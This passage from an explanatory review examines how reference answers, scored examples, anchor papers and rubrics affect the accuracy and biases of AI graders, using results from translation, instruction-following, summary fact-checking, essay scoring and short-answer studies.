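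The matching phrases suggest why. The sequence of four words or punctuation marks that the winning system most often shared with the standard references was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. The top matches with the paraphrases were informative phrases, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

The standard references were worse to score against than the paraphrases, even though human raters judged them slightly more accurate (85.3 against 81.8). Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters marked the paraphrases down partly because a translation is harder to check when its structure differs from the original. If so, the raters had a mild version of the same bias.

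Two remedies didn't remove the problem. Scoring against two standard translations at once worked no better than scoring against the better one alone, probably because both translators wrote translationese. BERTScore, which compares representations of meaning instead of exact words, did better with paraphrased references than with standard ones (0.82 against 0.78), so it also seems to have been sensitive to style.

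Overlap is still a better guide to quality than these failures might suggest. *BLEUBERI* reports that BLEU, using references written by AI models, agreed with human preferences between chatbot responses nearly as well as leading reward models, which developers train to predict such preferences. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had people choose the better of two responses to everyday instructions. Picking the response with more ROUGE overlap with a human-written one matched their choices 60.3% of the time, compared with 59.4% for GPT-4 grading without a reference and 48.2% for random choice. A grader that rewards resemblance can therefore do well on average and still underrate good answers that are unusual.

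### The case for references

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of references for open-ended instructions in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Eleven AI graders, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, chose the better of two responses in 1,385 pairs from five datasets. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the graders, wrote the references. A choice counted as accurate if it matched the human choice in the original dataset. The human labellers had never seen GPT-4o's references, so their choices are a much better standard for detecting conformity than those in *No Free Labels*, where labellers marked against the same reference as the graders.

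One prompt used no reference. The main reference prompt, RefEval, presented the reference as an example of a successful response and gave instructions for using it to check facts and quality. With another, RefMatch, the grader had to choose the response more similar to the reference. RefMatch tested more than resemblance, because shared words or formatting didn't count as a match if the response failed to follow the instruction.

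| Dataset | Accuracy, no reference | Accuracy, RefMatch | Accuracy, RefEval | Agreement between graders, no reference | Agreement between graders, RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 83.4% | 84.6% | 86.8% | 81.0% | 85.3% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 67.8% | 74.1% | 74.9% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| MTBench | 70.9% | 76.3% | 76.7% | 75.4% | 82.4% |
| InstruSum | 71.0% | 72.9% | 74.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
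| HREF | 75.4% | 80.4% | 82.7% | 74.2% | 81.8% |
| Average | 73.7% | 77.7% | 79.1% | 76.6% | 81.4% |

The references raised both accuracy and agreement. RefMatch produced about three quarters of the gain in accuracy, so on these datasets the response more like GPT-4o's was usually better.

Greater accuracy makes graders agree more often even if their errors are no more correlated. If two graders are each right with probability a and their errors have correlation ρ, they agree with probability 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ). Putting the averages into this formula gives an error correlation of about 0.40 without references and 0.44 with them. If the correlation had stayed at 0.40, the gain in accuracy alone would have raised agreement to about 80%, compared with the actual 81.4%. So most of the extra agreement seems to come from graders being right more often.

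The change in correlation differs between datasets, however. On LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse response is attractive but doesn't follow the instruction, the correlation falls from about 0.44 to 0.40 by the same calculation. On MTBench, whose conversations include writing and role-play, it rises from about 0.40 to 0.51. These are rough estimates that treat 11 different graders as interchangeable. They suggest that the references corrected a shared mistake in the first dataset and added some shared mistakes in the second.

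The accuracy gain on MTBench is also doubtful, because Shi and colleagues' prompt without a reference scored unusually low there. Two older prompts without references scored 74.6% and 76.5%, and adding a reference to either changed the result by no more than 0.1 points. RefEval's 76.7% is therefore only 0.2 points above the best result without a reference.

The wording of the prompt mattered elsewhere too. Across all five datasets, adding a reference to the older prompts raised accuracy by about 2 points, compared with 5.4 for RefEval. But RefEval's instruction that extraneous content "that goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output should be discouraged" could penalise good answers. If someone asks how to prepare for a job interview and the reference gives four useful tips, a strict grader would mark down a response for including a fifth useful tip.

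### Strong graders gained little

The weakest graders benefited most from a reference answer. Mistral Nemo rose from 63.7% to 73.2%, and Mistral 7B from 61.2% to 69.6%. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the 11 graders without a reference, went from 85.6% to 85.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%.

GPT-4o's score rose from 86.8% to 87.6% when it graded with references it had written itself, though an older prompt without a reference had already reached 86.9%. It scored 84.6% with RefMatch, which asks the grader to look for similarity to the reference. That was worse than using no reference. These results fit the explanation that a reference mainly supplies competence the grader lacks. A weak grader benefits from copying a stronger model's judgement, but a strong grader that relies on a reference may be giving up better judgement of its own.

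Shi and colleagues also tested whether better references would help strong graders. A human expert, who did not see the candidate responses, improved some of GPT-4o's references for LLMBar-Adversarial, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. But the 23 edited references all came from items GPT-4o had previously misjudged, so its score had much more room to rise than to fall. GPT-4.1 gained about as much, from 86.7% to 88.6%, though many of the same items may have been difficult for it too.

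References also helped when graders scored one response at a time from 1 to 5. Average accuracy rose from 67.8% to 73.6% for the 11 graders, and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A reference probably gives graders a fixed point on the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that, without a reference, some graders gave average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to the responses that GPT-4 had rejected.

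### Training with a reference-guided grader

Shi and colleagues then used the method for training. They first trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to imitate references written by DeepSeek-V3. Each model next wrote five responses to each of 60,000 instructions and graded them itself by comparing them in pairs. They then trained each model to favor the response it had judged best over the one it had judged worst.

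| Model | Benchmark | Grader had no reference | Grader had a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval | 67.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard | 53.8 | 58.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AlpacaEval | 65.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arena-Hard | 71.8 | 74.1 |

Both models gained substantially in coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, Llama gained considerably but Qwen gained less. Shi and colleagues think that using a reference well is harder in open-ended tasks and needs more preparatory training than Qwen had received.

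On both benchmarks, an AI grader compares a model's responses with GPT-4's, so no human confirmed the improvement. The scores also don't show whether training made the models' responses more alike, which is a risk when every reference comes from one model.

### Which tasks gain

The five datasets contain less variety than "open-ended" might suggest. LLMBar consists of pairs selected for an objective difference in quality. Shi and colleagues kept only the InstruSum summaries on which every annotator had agreed. They used Lyu and colleagues' dataset for classification, questions about a supplied text, extraction, generation and rewriting. They left out six other tasks, including brainstorming and open questions, which they considered more subjective, and summarisation, which InstruSum already covered.

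Lyu and colleagues' own results cover those tasks. They collected four human judgements on each of 1,752 pairs of responses. As in Shi and colleagues' study, the human judges did not see the reference. The table gives the percentage of choices on which each grader agreed with people, with and without a human-written reference.

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B, no reference | Llama 3.1 70B, reference | GPT-4 Turbo, no reference | GPT-4 Turbo, reference |
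|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 64.8 | 73.0 | 63.6 | 67.8 |
| Reasoning about numbers | 66.8 | 73.8 | 69.8 | 70.5 |
| Generation, such as writing a poem | 64.1 | 70.3 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Extraction | 69.7 | 75.6 | 72.5 | 75.6 |
| Combining several documents | 63.5 | 66.0 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
| Classification | 66.0 | 68.1 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| Rewriting | 73.4 | 75.4 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
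| Summarisation | 68.0 | 66.9 | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| Brainstorming | 65.3 | 62.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| Open questions | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| Fact checking | 69.0 | 64.0 | 61.5 | 64.3 |
| All tasks | 66.2 | 67.9 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

With Llama 3.1 70B, the reference helped in all five tasks Shi and colleagues kept but hurt in four of the six they left out. Their average would probably have risen less if they had included all eleven tasks. The pattern is weaker with GPT-4 Turbo, which gained on summarisation and open questions and lost slightly on generation.

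The table doesn't show a clear split between tasks with one good answer and tasks with many. Llama gained 6 points on generation, where an instruction might be to write a poem about tacos, and lost 5 on fact checking. Each task has only about 160 pairs, so a change of 3 points is about five pairs. People also agreed with each other only 67.0% of the time overall and 62.6% on brainstorming, which leaves little room for any grader to improve.

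Human-written references helped AI graders more than references by GPT-4 Turbo did. The opposite was true for ROUGE and another similarity measure. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to style, since responses by different models resemble each other more than they resemble human writing. This is similar to the translationese problem, except that the shared style comes from AI models instead of translators.

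### A reference summary beside the article

Kumar and colleagues report much worse results for references. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check machine-written news summaries from the FRANK dataset for factual errors. Human annotators had already labelled 320 of the sentences as containing an error and 312 as error-free. The researchers gave the model each summary alone, with the original article, with a correct human-written summary of the same article, or with both.

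Kumar and colleagues again measured balanced accuracy, which averages a grader's accuracy on faulty sentences and its accuracy on correct ones, so a grader that flags every sentence scores only 0.5. In the reference-only row below, the share of faulty sentences flagged is calculated from the other two figures.

| What the grader saw besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
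|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the grader the article made it much less likely to flag correct sentences as errors. Adding a correct reference summary undid most of this improvement, raising the share of correct sentences flagged from 31% to 70%. The grader also found more of the real errors, but mainly because it flagged more sentences overall. Two repeat runs with both the article and the summary gave balanced accuracies of 0.619 and 0.627.

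Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that a reference summary includes only some of an article's facts. Suppose an article reports that a flood damaged a bridge, closed a school and cost the town £2 million. The reference summary mentions the bridge and the cost, and the summary under review mentions the school. The sentence about the school is true, but nothing in the reference supports it. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) uses the term "solution fixation" for graders' general tendency to penalise valid solutions that differ from the reference.

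This doesn't explain why the grader failed to check the sentence against the article, which it also had. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the grader compared the two summaries instead because they were short, and comparing them was easier than searching the article for the relevant passage. They present this as an interpretation, since they measured only the verdicts.

The same researchers found the opposite for questions with a single answer. On 500 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong, balanced accuracy was 0.645 when the grader had only the question and answer, 0.852 when it also had a relevant passage, and 0.919 when it had the reference answer instead of the passage. Giving the grader both the passage and the reference improved balanced accuracy by 0.051 over the passage alone. The reference made correct answers easy to recognise, but it also helped the grader catch more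 of the wrong answers (88.2%) than the passage did (85.0%).

Another result from this test suggests that a grader can fixate on one answer even without a reference. The grader wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when given the question and answer but no supporting passage, and 20% when given only the answer. Kumar and colleagues think the question led the grader to form its own idea of the right answer, which then worked like a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

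The summary experiment used one dataset and one grader, and its three authors all work for the company Hosho. Two design choices probably inflated the number of false accusations. The grader reviewed each summary three times, and a complaint counted if it appeared in any review. Another AI model then decided which complaints matched which labelled errors, and no human checked its decisions. Both choices applied to every condition, so they are unlikely to explain the whole jump from 31% to 70%, but a single review might have produced lower figures.

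### Why the studies disagree

A reference can help even when the source text is available, so having that text can't by itself explain the difference. InstruSum items also come with the document to be summarised, and adding a reference raised the 11 graders' average accuracy from 71.0% to 74.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed (81.0% to 80.7%).

The grader's task probably matters more. Shi and colleagues' graders chose between two responses, while Kumar and colleagues' grader looked for errors in one. Suppose two summaries each contain a true sentence that is missing from the reference, and the grader treats both sentences as errors. These mistakes may cancel out if the grader is choosing the better summary, but if it is checking each sentence, it reports two errors that don't exist. Even when choosing, the mistakes won't cancel if only one summary has extra material, so choosing between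 responses can hide this bias but doesn't remove it.

This also limits what we can conclude from the gains in 1-to-5 scoring. Shi and colleagues counted a pair of scores as accurate if the better response got the higher one. A reference that made a grader too harsh on both responses would not lower accuracy on this measure, but it could matter a great deal to a student who needs a particular mark to pass.

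InstruSum's instructions are also more specific about what a summary should cover. An instruction might set the length, style or focus, so two good summaries that follow it should share more content than two general summaries of a news story. A reference that follows the same instruction is therefore better evidence of what a response should include.

The prompts also differed, in that RefEval's explained how to use the reference. Kumar and colleagues kept the rest of their prompt the same in every condition, so their grader presumably had little guidance on how a reference summary, which may omit true facts, differs from a source, which is supposed to contain them. Better instructions might have reduced the false accusations, but nobody has tried RefEval on the FRANK summaries.

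The effect of the grader's strength is harder to assess. In Shi and colleagues' results, weak graders gained the most from references. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already fairly good at checking summaries once it had the article, so it had more room to get worse. But Kumar and colleagues tried the reference summaries only with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so we can't tell whether a weaker grader would have got worse by less. Gemini 2.5 Flash and all of Shi and colleagues' graders are also well behind the best models of late 2026, which may be better at using a source and a reference together.

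When a grader doesn't have the source, a reference can replace it only if it contains the facts that decide the verdict. A reference answer to a factual question does, but a reference summary of a news article leaves out most of the article. Giving Gemini the reference summary without the article made no clear difference to its balanced accuracy. Because the summary is incomplete, a mismatch with it is weak evidence of an error. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* found the same for incomplete references to factual questions. Mismatches are much more common with summaries, because two careful writers will often pick different facts from the same article.

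## Do scored examples steady an AI grader's marks or pull them?

A reference answer usually shows the best response, but a scored example can illustrate any mark on the scale. An AI grader might use an essay marked 3 out of 5 in several ways.

An AI grader might learn from a scored example what a 3 means. A rubric may require "some detail" without defining how much is enough, and a sample essay helps to settle that. The grader should then tell a 3 from a 2 or a 4 more reliably, so its ranking of essays should be closer to that of experienced markers.

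The example might instead change the level or spread of all the marks. A grader that gives most essays a 4 or 5 may give lower marks after it is shown a respectable essay scored 3. This is useful if its marks were too high, but it doesn't help the grader tell which of two essays is better.

The grader might also drift toward the example's score and give more 3s whatever the essays are like. This differs from conformity, which favours responses that resemble the example. A pull toward 3 would raise the mark of a terrible essay and lower the mark of an excellent one, even if neither resembled the example.

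### Reference answers labelled 1 to 5

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe an AI grader that marked the output of a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of a 4-point response to the grader's prompt, its marks for unrelated responses changed. This led them to test five graders on two sets of human-scored, AI-written responses, BiGGen Bench (2,780 responses) and FLASK (2,001).

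Each grader marked the responses on a five-point scale, first without a reference answer and then with one labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The references labelled 5 came with the datasets. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produced the others. One model wrote an answer to fit the rubric's description of a score, and the other checked that it did.

The flip rate is the percentage of responses whose mark changes when the prompt changes:

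flip rate = 100% × (responses that get a different mark) / (all responses)

If a new prompt changes 40 marks out of 100, the flip rate is 40%, whether the marks move by one point or four and whether they get better or worse. The table gives the flip rate for adding a reference labelled 5. For comparison, it also gives the flip rate for listing the rubric's score descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of 1 up to 5, a change that shouldn't matter.

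| Grader | BiGGen Bench, reference added | FLASK, reference added | BiGGen Bench, rubric reversed | FLASK, rubric reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 45.6% | 23.6% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.0% | 45.1% | 24.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.6% | 44.6% | 28.6% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.5% | 40.5% | 46.2% | 32.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 35.4% | 48.6% | 31.0% | 27.4% |

The reference changed 35% to 49% of the marks. Some of these changes probably reflect general instability, since reversing the rubric changed at least a fifth of the marks for every grader. But the reference had a larger effect than the reversal in nine of the ten comparisons. When GPT-4o changed a mark, it moved it by an average of about 1.2 points on BiGGen Bench and 1.6 on FLASK.

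These changes seem to have been improvements on the whole. Li and colleagues report that a reference labelled 5 gave the best or nearly the best match with human scores on both datasets. Without a reference, GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.57 on BiGGen Bench and 0.55 on FLASK. With a top-mark reference, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.63 in a separate check, but that check also took the majority of three markings, which may have contributed to the gain.

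References labelled 1 to 4 had a different effect. DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen graders tended to give marks close to the one on the reference. This looks like a pull toward the number shown, and it is a good reason not to put a single mid-scale example in a prompt. (Human examiners who saw mid-band scripts became stricter, so a mid-scale example can mislead people too.)

A top-mark reference may avoid this problem because the grader can score each response by how far it falls short of the reference. An example worth 3 doesn't show what a 1 or a 5 looks like. DeepSeek-V3 also gave more than half of all responses a 5 when it had no reference, so a reference showing what a 5 required may have made it stricter.

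The experiment can't show whether the mark or the text caused the pull, because each mark came with a different answer. A weak answer might affect a grader even without a mark. The reference answers with top marks also came from a different source than the others. Giving graders the same answer with different marks would separate these explanations.

### The order of the examples

*The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2024) provides clearer evidence of a pull. Six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 marked 72 essays by learners of English, which experts had rated high, medium or low. One of the 118 prompts had no examples, and the others had one to three, covering every possible sequence of high, medium and low ratings.

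The GPT-3.5 versions gave higher marks when the last example was a high-rated essay and lower marks when it was a low-rated one. Reordering the examples doesn't change the information they contain about the standard, so this effect can't come from a better understanding of the scale. Yoshida's regression coefficients imply that, for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, ending on a high-rated essay instead of a low-rated one raised marks by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the difference was about 0.06 points.

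Examples that pull marks up or down can accidentally make them more accurate. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was too generous without examples, and ending the set of examples with a low-rated essay improved its agreement with the experts. The November 2023 version was too harsh, and the same ending made its agreement worse. So a set of examples may work well with one grader only because it offsets that grader's bias, and it could make marks less accurate after the developer updates the model.

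The rating of the last example affected the marks more than the number of examples with each rating did. The latest version of GPT-4 in the study agreed with the experts most when it had no examples. These models are now very old, and 72 essays is a small sample, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current graders.

Another option is to choose examples to suit each essay. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), researchers gave GPT-4 the three marked essays most similar to the one it was grading. This consistently worked better than choosing essays at random from different quality levels, and adding more examples brought diminishing returns. Similar essays often deserve similar marks, so a grader could do fairly well just by copying the marks it saw. An unusual essay would benefit less, because even its closest matches might not be much like it.

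### Five anchor papers in the prompt

*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested anchor papers in a school assessment. GPT-OSS-120B marked 500 stories from each of grades 6, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two trained people had already marked each story.

All six prompts contained the writing task and the rubric. One had nothing else, one added five marked anchor papers (one for each score), and one told the grader to reason through the story's strengths and weaknesses in five steps. The other three used the same approaches within a much more detailed prompt based on evidence-centred design, a method test designers use to specify what a test measures and what counts as evidence of it. This prompt told the grader to identify evidence in the story, match it to the rubric, explain the mark, and check whether copying,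 length or spelling errors might be distorting its judgement.

The evidence-centred prompt with anchor papers included an analysis of why each anchor paper had earned its mark. The table below uses quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered marks that weights a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

| Prompt | Exact matches with human marks, grades 6 / 7 / 8 | Weighted kappa, grades 6 / 7 / 8 |
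|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 42% / 45% / 50% | 0.63 / 0.64 / 0.64 |
| Rubric and anchor papers | 43% / 49% / 53% | 0.70 / 0.69 / 0.71 |
| Rubric and reasoning steps | 38% / 42% / 45% | 0.50 / 0.52 / 0.55 |
| Evidence-centred | 49% / 54% / 58% | 0.68 / 0.73 / 0.71 |
| Evidence-centred with analysed anchor papers | 60% / 71% / 79% | 0.81 / 0.85 / 0.89 |
| Evidence-centred with reasoning steps | 46% / 48% / 58% | 0.65 / 0.62 / 0.67 |

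Adding anchor papers with only their marks raised weighted kappa by an average of 0.07. Adding analysed anchor papers to the evidence-centred prompt raised it by 0.14. The human markers still agreed with each other more closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.94 to 0.96.

Rank correlation with the human marks rose by only about 0.03 on average with the plain anchor papers, compared with about 0.10 with the analysed ones. The plain anchors may therefore have mainly corrected how the grader used the scale, while the analysed ones may also have helped it tell better stories from worse ones.

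The anchors showed no sign of pulling marks toward one number, probably because every score had an anchor. The grader gave too many 2s with all six prompts, but the evidence-centred prompt with anchors came closest to the human distribution. The ordinary prompt with reasoning steps did worst, with the grader giving a 2 to about 59% of stories, compared with 20% for the human markers.

We can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from the analyses, because the prompt with analysed anchors also included a warning that a response could earn a score "with a combination of features that differs from the anchor". Xiong and colleagues didn't test the two separately, and they used only one grader.

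It is also unclear whether the anchors led to conformity. The grade 6 task asks students to retell a babysitting story from another character's point of view. All four anchor papers that earned more than 0 are told by Connor, a boy who gets stuck beside a washing machine. A student could just as well choose Jason, an older boy who resents having a babysitter close to his own age. Comparing marks for Connor stories and equally good Jason stories, with and without the anchors, would test for conformity directly, but the published results don't separate stories by narrator.

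### Realistic marks in the wrong order

Scored examples can make a set of marks look much more plausible without making it more accurate for individual students. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* includes a test on 275 physics essays, which the researchers grouped into 55 scripts of five. Without guidance, the AI graders were harsher than the human markers, and their marks were more spread out. Adding scored examples brought the average close to the human average and made the spread smaller than the human one, but the rank correlation with the human marks stayed near zero.

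The researchers illustrate the problem with five scripts that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives them 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12 respectively gets the average and spread exactly right but ranks the scripts in reverse order.

With only 55 scripts, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.27. The human marks were also imperfect and may account for some of the disagreement. Still, these results provide no evidence that the examples helped the graders recognise better essays.

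Xiong and colleagues' grader may have done better partly because its task was easier. The stories it marked ranged from copied text to polished narratives, and the human markers almost always agreed on them. University physics essays probably vary less in quality, and they are harder to judge.

Correcting the level of the marks is still worthwhile, because AI graders differ greatly in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI graders use the official criteria to mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. All 12 graders' marks correlated similarly with human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56, but the harshest and most generous graders differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. A student's chance of passing could depend heavily on which grader the school used.

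But adjusting the marks afterwards can fix this without examples in the prompt. Sunkavalli compared the graders' marks with human marks on a sample of essays, then adjusted the rest of the marks to remove the difference. In the worst case, this reduced the share of wrongful fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. Between 30 and 100 human-marked essays were enough for most of the possible improvement. Like the physics examples, the adjustment didn't resolve disagreements about particular essays, so examples in a prompt are most valuable if they improve the ranking.

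### Are examples worth more than a detailed rubric?

A longer rubric often adds little. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four graders mark 12,100 essays with the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it, or no rubric. Three graders did better with a rubric than without one, but the full version either raised weighted kappa by less than 0.01 over the summary or made no significant difference. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse as the rubric became more detailed because its marks became more generous.

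In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested five graders with both a full rubric and a short prompt that gave only the scale and the names of any traits to be marked separately, such as grammar or organisation. The full rubric helped all five when they gave each essay one overall mark. When they marked several traits, it usually made little difference or made agreement worse.

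The table compares these results with the gains from examples in Xiong and colleagues' study.

| Change to the prompt | Change in weighted kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric instead of only a scale, for one overall mark | +0.07 to +0.18 | Kucia and colleagues |
| Full rubric instead of trait names, for six traits | −0.09 to +0.03 | Kucia and colleagues |
| Full rubric instead of trait names, for three traits | −0.05 to −0.02 | Kucia and colleagues |
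| Five anchor papers added to a full rubric | +0.06 to +0.07 | Xiong and colleagues |
| Evidence-centred instructions added to a full rubric | +0.05 to +0.09 | Xiong and colleagues |
| Five analysed anchor papers added to those instructions | +0.12 to +0.18 | Xiong and colleagues |

The rows from different studies aren't strictly comparable because the essays and most of the graders differed. The largest gain from a full rubric also came from GPT-OSS-120B, which had plenty of room to improve because its weighted kappa was only 0.12 without the rubric. The fairest comparison is within Xiong and colleagues' study, where plain anchor papers and better instructions helped about equally. Using both, with analyses attached to the anchors, raised weighted kappa by about 0.21 on average, more than the two separate gains combined (0.14).

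A grader that already has a clear short rubric would therefore probably gain more from a few well-explained examples than from a longer rubric. But this conclusion depends heavily on one study of one grader. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* and noticed higher agreement where graders had detailed rubrics and sample essays. They concluded that the studies differed too much to show whether the rubrics and samples were responsible.

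### More consistent, but not clearly more accurate

AI graders often give the same response different marks. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that when graders without references marked each response ten times, only about 40% to 80% of their marks matched the most common mark for that response. Scored examples might reduce this variation.

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of examples on a different kind of consistency. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and asked GPT-4 to choose the better answer in each pair. They then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 52 pairs (65.0%) without examples and 62 pairs (77.5%) with three examples.

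The three examples showed a win for the first answer, a win for the second and a tie. GPT-4 had written the example verdicts, so they didn't bring in an outside standard. It may just have learned to call more ties, which would make its verdicts more consistent when the answers were so similar. Zheng and colleagues warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy" and that the examples might introduce new biases. They found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences about as often with the examples as without them.

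Repeated marking has the same limitation. Sunkavalli found that averaging at most two markings was enough to make a grader's marks highly repeatable. But on ENEM and three of the four sets of English essays, the graders' marks were still less accurate than those of a second trained human.

### Different graders, the same mistakes

Using several AI graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this with three ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and with Jev, one of the decision models Subramanian tested. All four marked the same responses using the same written criteria and no examples.

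The AI graders agreed more with each other than with the human labels on all seven datasets where they chose between ordered levels. For essays by English learners, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between graders and 0.18 between graders and humans. For one set of chatbot replies, the figures were 0.66 and 0.31.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took the 12 wrong marks that Jev had been most confident about in each dataset. The three language models gave these 84 items 252 marks, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's mistake exactly. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have matched. More expensive models from the same companies repeated Jev's mistakes 94.8% of the time, so stronger graders barely helped.

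Some of the marks counted as mistakes may have been reasonable. Most of the datasets had several human raters, who disagreed on 62 of the 72 items in those datasets. When people are divided, a grader that differs from their rounded average isn't necessarily wrong. This doesn't explain the errors on items where the human raters were unanimous.

The graders all marked the learner essays too harshly, which explains many of their errors. Human raters put 36.3% of their marks in the top two levels, while none of the graders put more than 4.2% there. Kucia and colleagues also found that all five of their graders were too harsh on essays from the same collection. But another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, matched the human marks about as often as the human raters matched each other, so this harshness isn't inevitable.

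Rao and Callison-Burch suggest marking these essays again with an exemplar for each level. If the graders are harsh because the written criteria leave out something the human raters knew, exemplars might supply it, and the graders would then share fewer errors. If the harshness comes from similar training data, exemplars might raise the marks but leave the graders wrong about the same essays.

The exemplars could also create new shared errors, like those in the invented example with 100 answers. Testing this would require several graders, each marking with and without the exemplars, but Xiong and colleagues used only one grader.

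## How often are correct answers rejected for differing from the reference?

If exemplars make graders favor conformity, graders should wrongly reject correct answers that differ from the exemplar. Several studies have counted how often graders reject correct answers, but a high count doesn't prove that the exemplar caused the rejections, because a strict grader will reject some correct answers with or without one. In Han and colleagues' solar-cell test, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected far more correct answers without a reference than with one.

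To show that an exemplar causes rejections, researchers must have the same grader mark the same answers with and without it. Kumar and colleagues did this with news summaries and found that a reference summary more than doubled the share of correct sentences that the grader flagged as errors. Most studies of wrongly rejected answers do not make this comparison.

### Short answers

In *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o graded its own answers to questions about South Korean fire-safety law. Members of the public had sent these questions to the National Fire Agency, whose replies served as reference answers. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was factually correct and comprehensive enough compared with the agency's reply. Two of the researchers also rated the answers and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88).

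| | Humans accepted the answer | Humans rejected the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o accepted it | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o rejected it | 10.8% | 27.1% |

GPT-4o wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers. Humans accepted only 72% of the answers, so GPT-4o rejected 15% of the correct ones (the false-negative rate). These mistakes made up 28.5% of its rejections. Other studies differ in which of these three rates they report, so their percentages are easy to misread.

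Chae and colleagues think the main cause was that many official answers were short, and GPT-4o tended to penalise answers that gave more detail. In one case, someone asked whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp could go without fire detectors. The agency replied that an exemption for places with outside airflow might apply, and recommended asking the local fire station. The model's answer listed eight kinds of exempt place, including that one. The human raters accepted this answer, but GPT-4o did not.

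This could be conformity, but the list also included bathrooms and foundries, which have nothing to do with ramps, so a strict grader might have failed the answer for not addressing the question even without seeing the official reply. The human raters also had the relevant legal documents, which GPT-4o lacked. GPT-4o never graded without the official answers, so the 15% is best read as an upper limit on the share of correct answers it rejected because of them. This limit holds only if the human raters were right, and they had seen the official answers too.

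Incomplete lists of accepted answers are a simpler problem. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models know the facts about English and Kiswahili that teachers need for early reading lessons. Some questions ask for a short answer, such as the Swahili term for the negated form of a verb. Three AI graders compared each response with a list of accepted answers, and the majority verdict counted. The graders' instructions allowed differences in capitalisation, hyphenation and spacing, but not synonyms.

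While developing the test, Lelièvre and colleagues noticed that many models failed certain questions because they gave the same valid synonym, which wasn't on the list of accepted answers. A native Kiswahili speaker later edited 10 of the 138 questions, mostly to add valid answers missed by the AI model that wrote the questions. The researchers don't give a false-negative rate, but it is probably lower in the final version than in the draft.

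The three graders agreed on 97.0% of the Kiswahili short answers and 92.1% of the English ones. They could still agree on a wrong grade, because if their shared list of accepted answers lacked a synonym, all three would reject the same correct response. The researchers found this problem by looking for answers that many models gave but that were marked wrong. This check is useful when the models are fairly strong, but it wouldn't find a valid answer that only one model gave.

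### Final answers in mathematics

Developers often train models on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker, a program that uses hand-written rules to compare a response's final answer with the reference. The checker ignores the working, so a response that uses an unusual method is still marked correct if it gives the expected answer in a form the rules cover. But the checker may reject an answer of 180 minutes when the reference is 3 hours.

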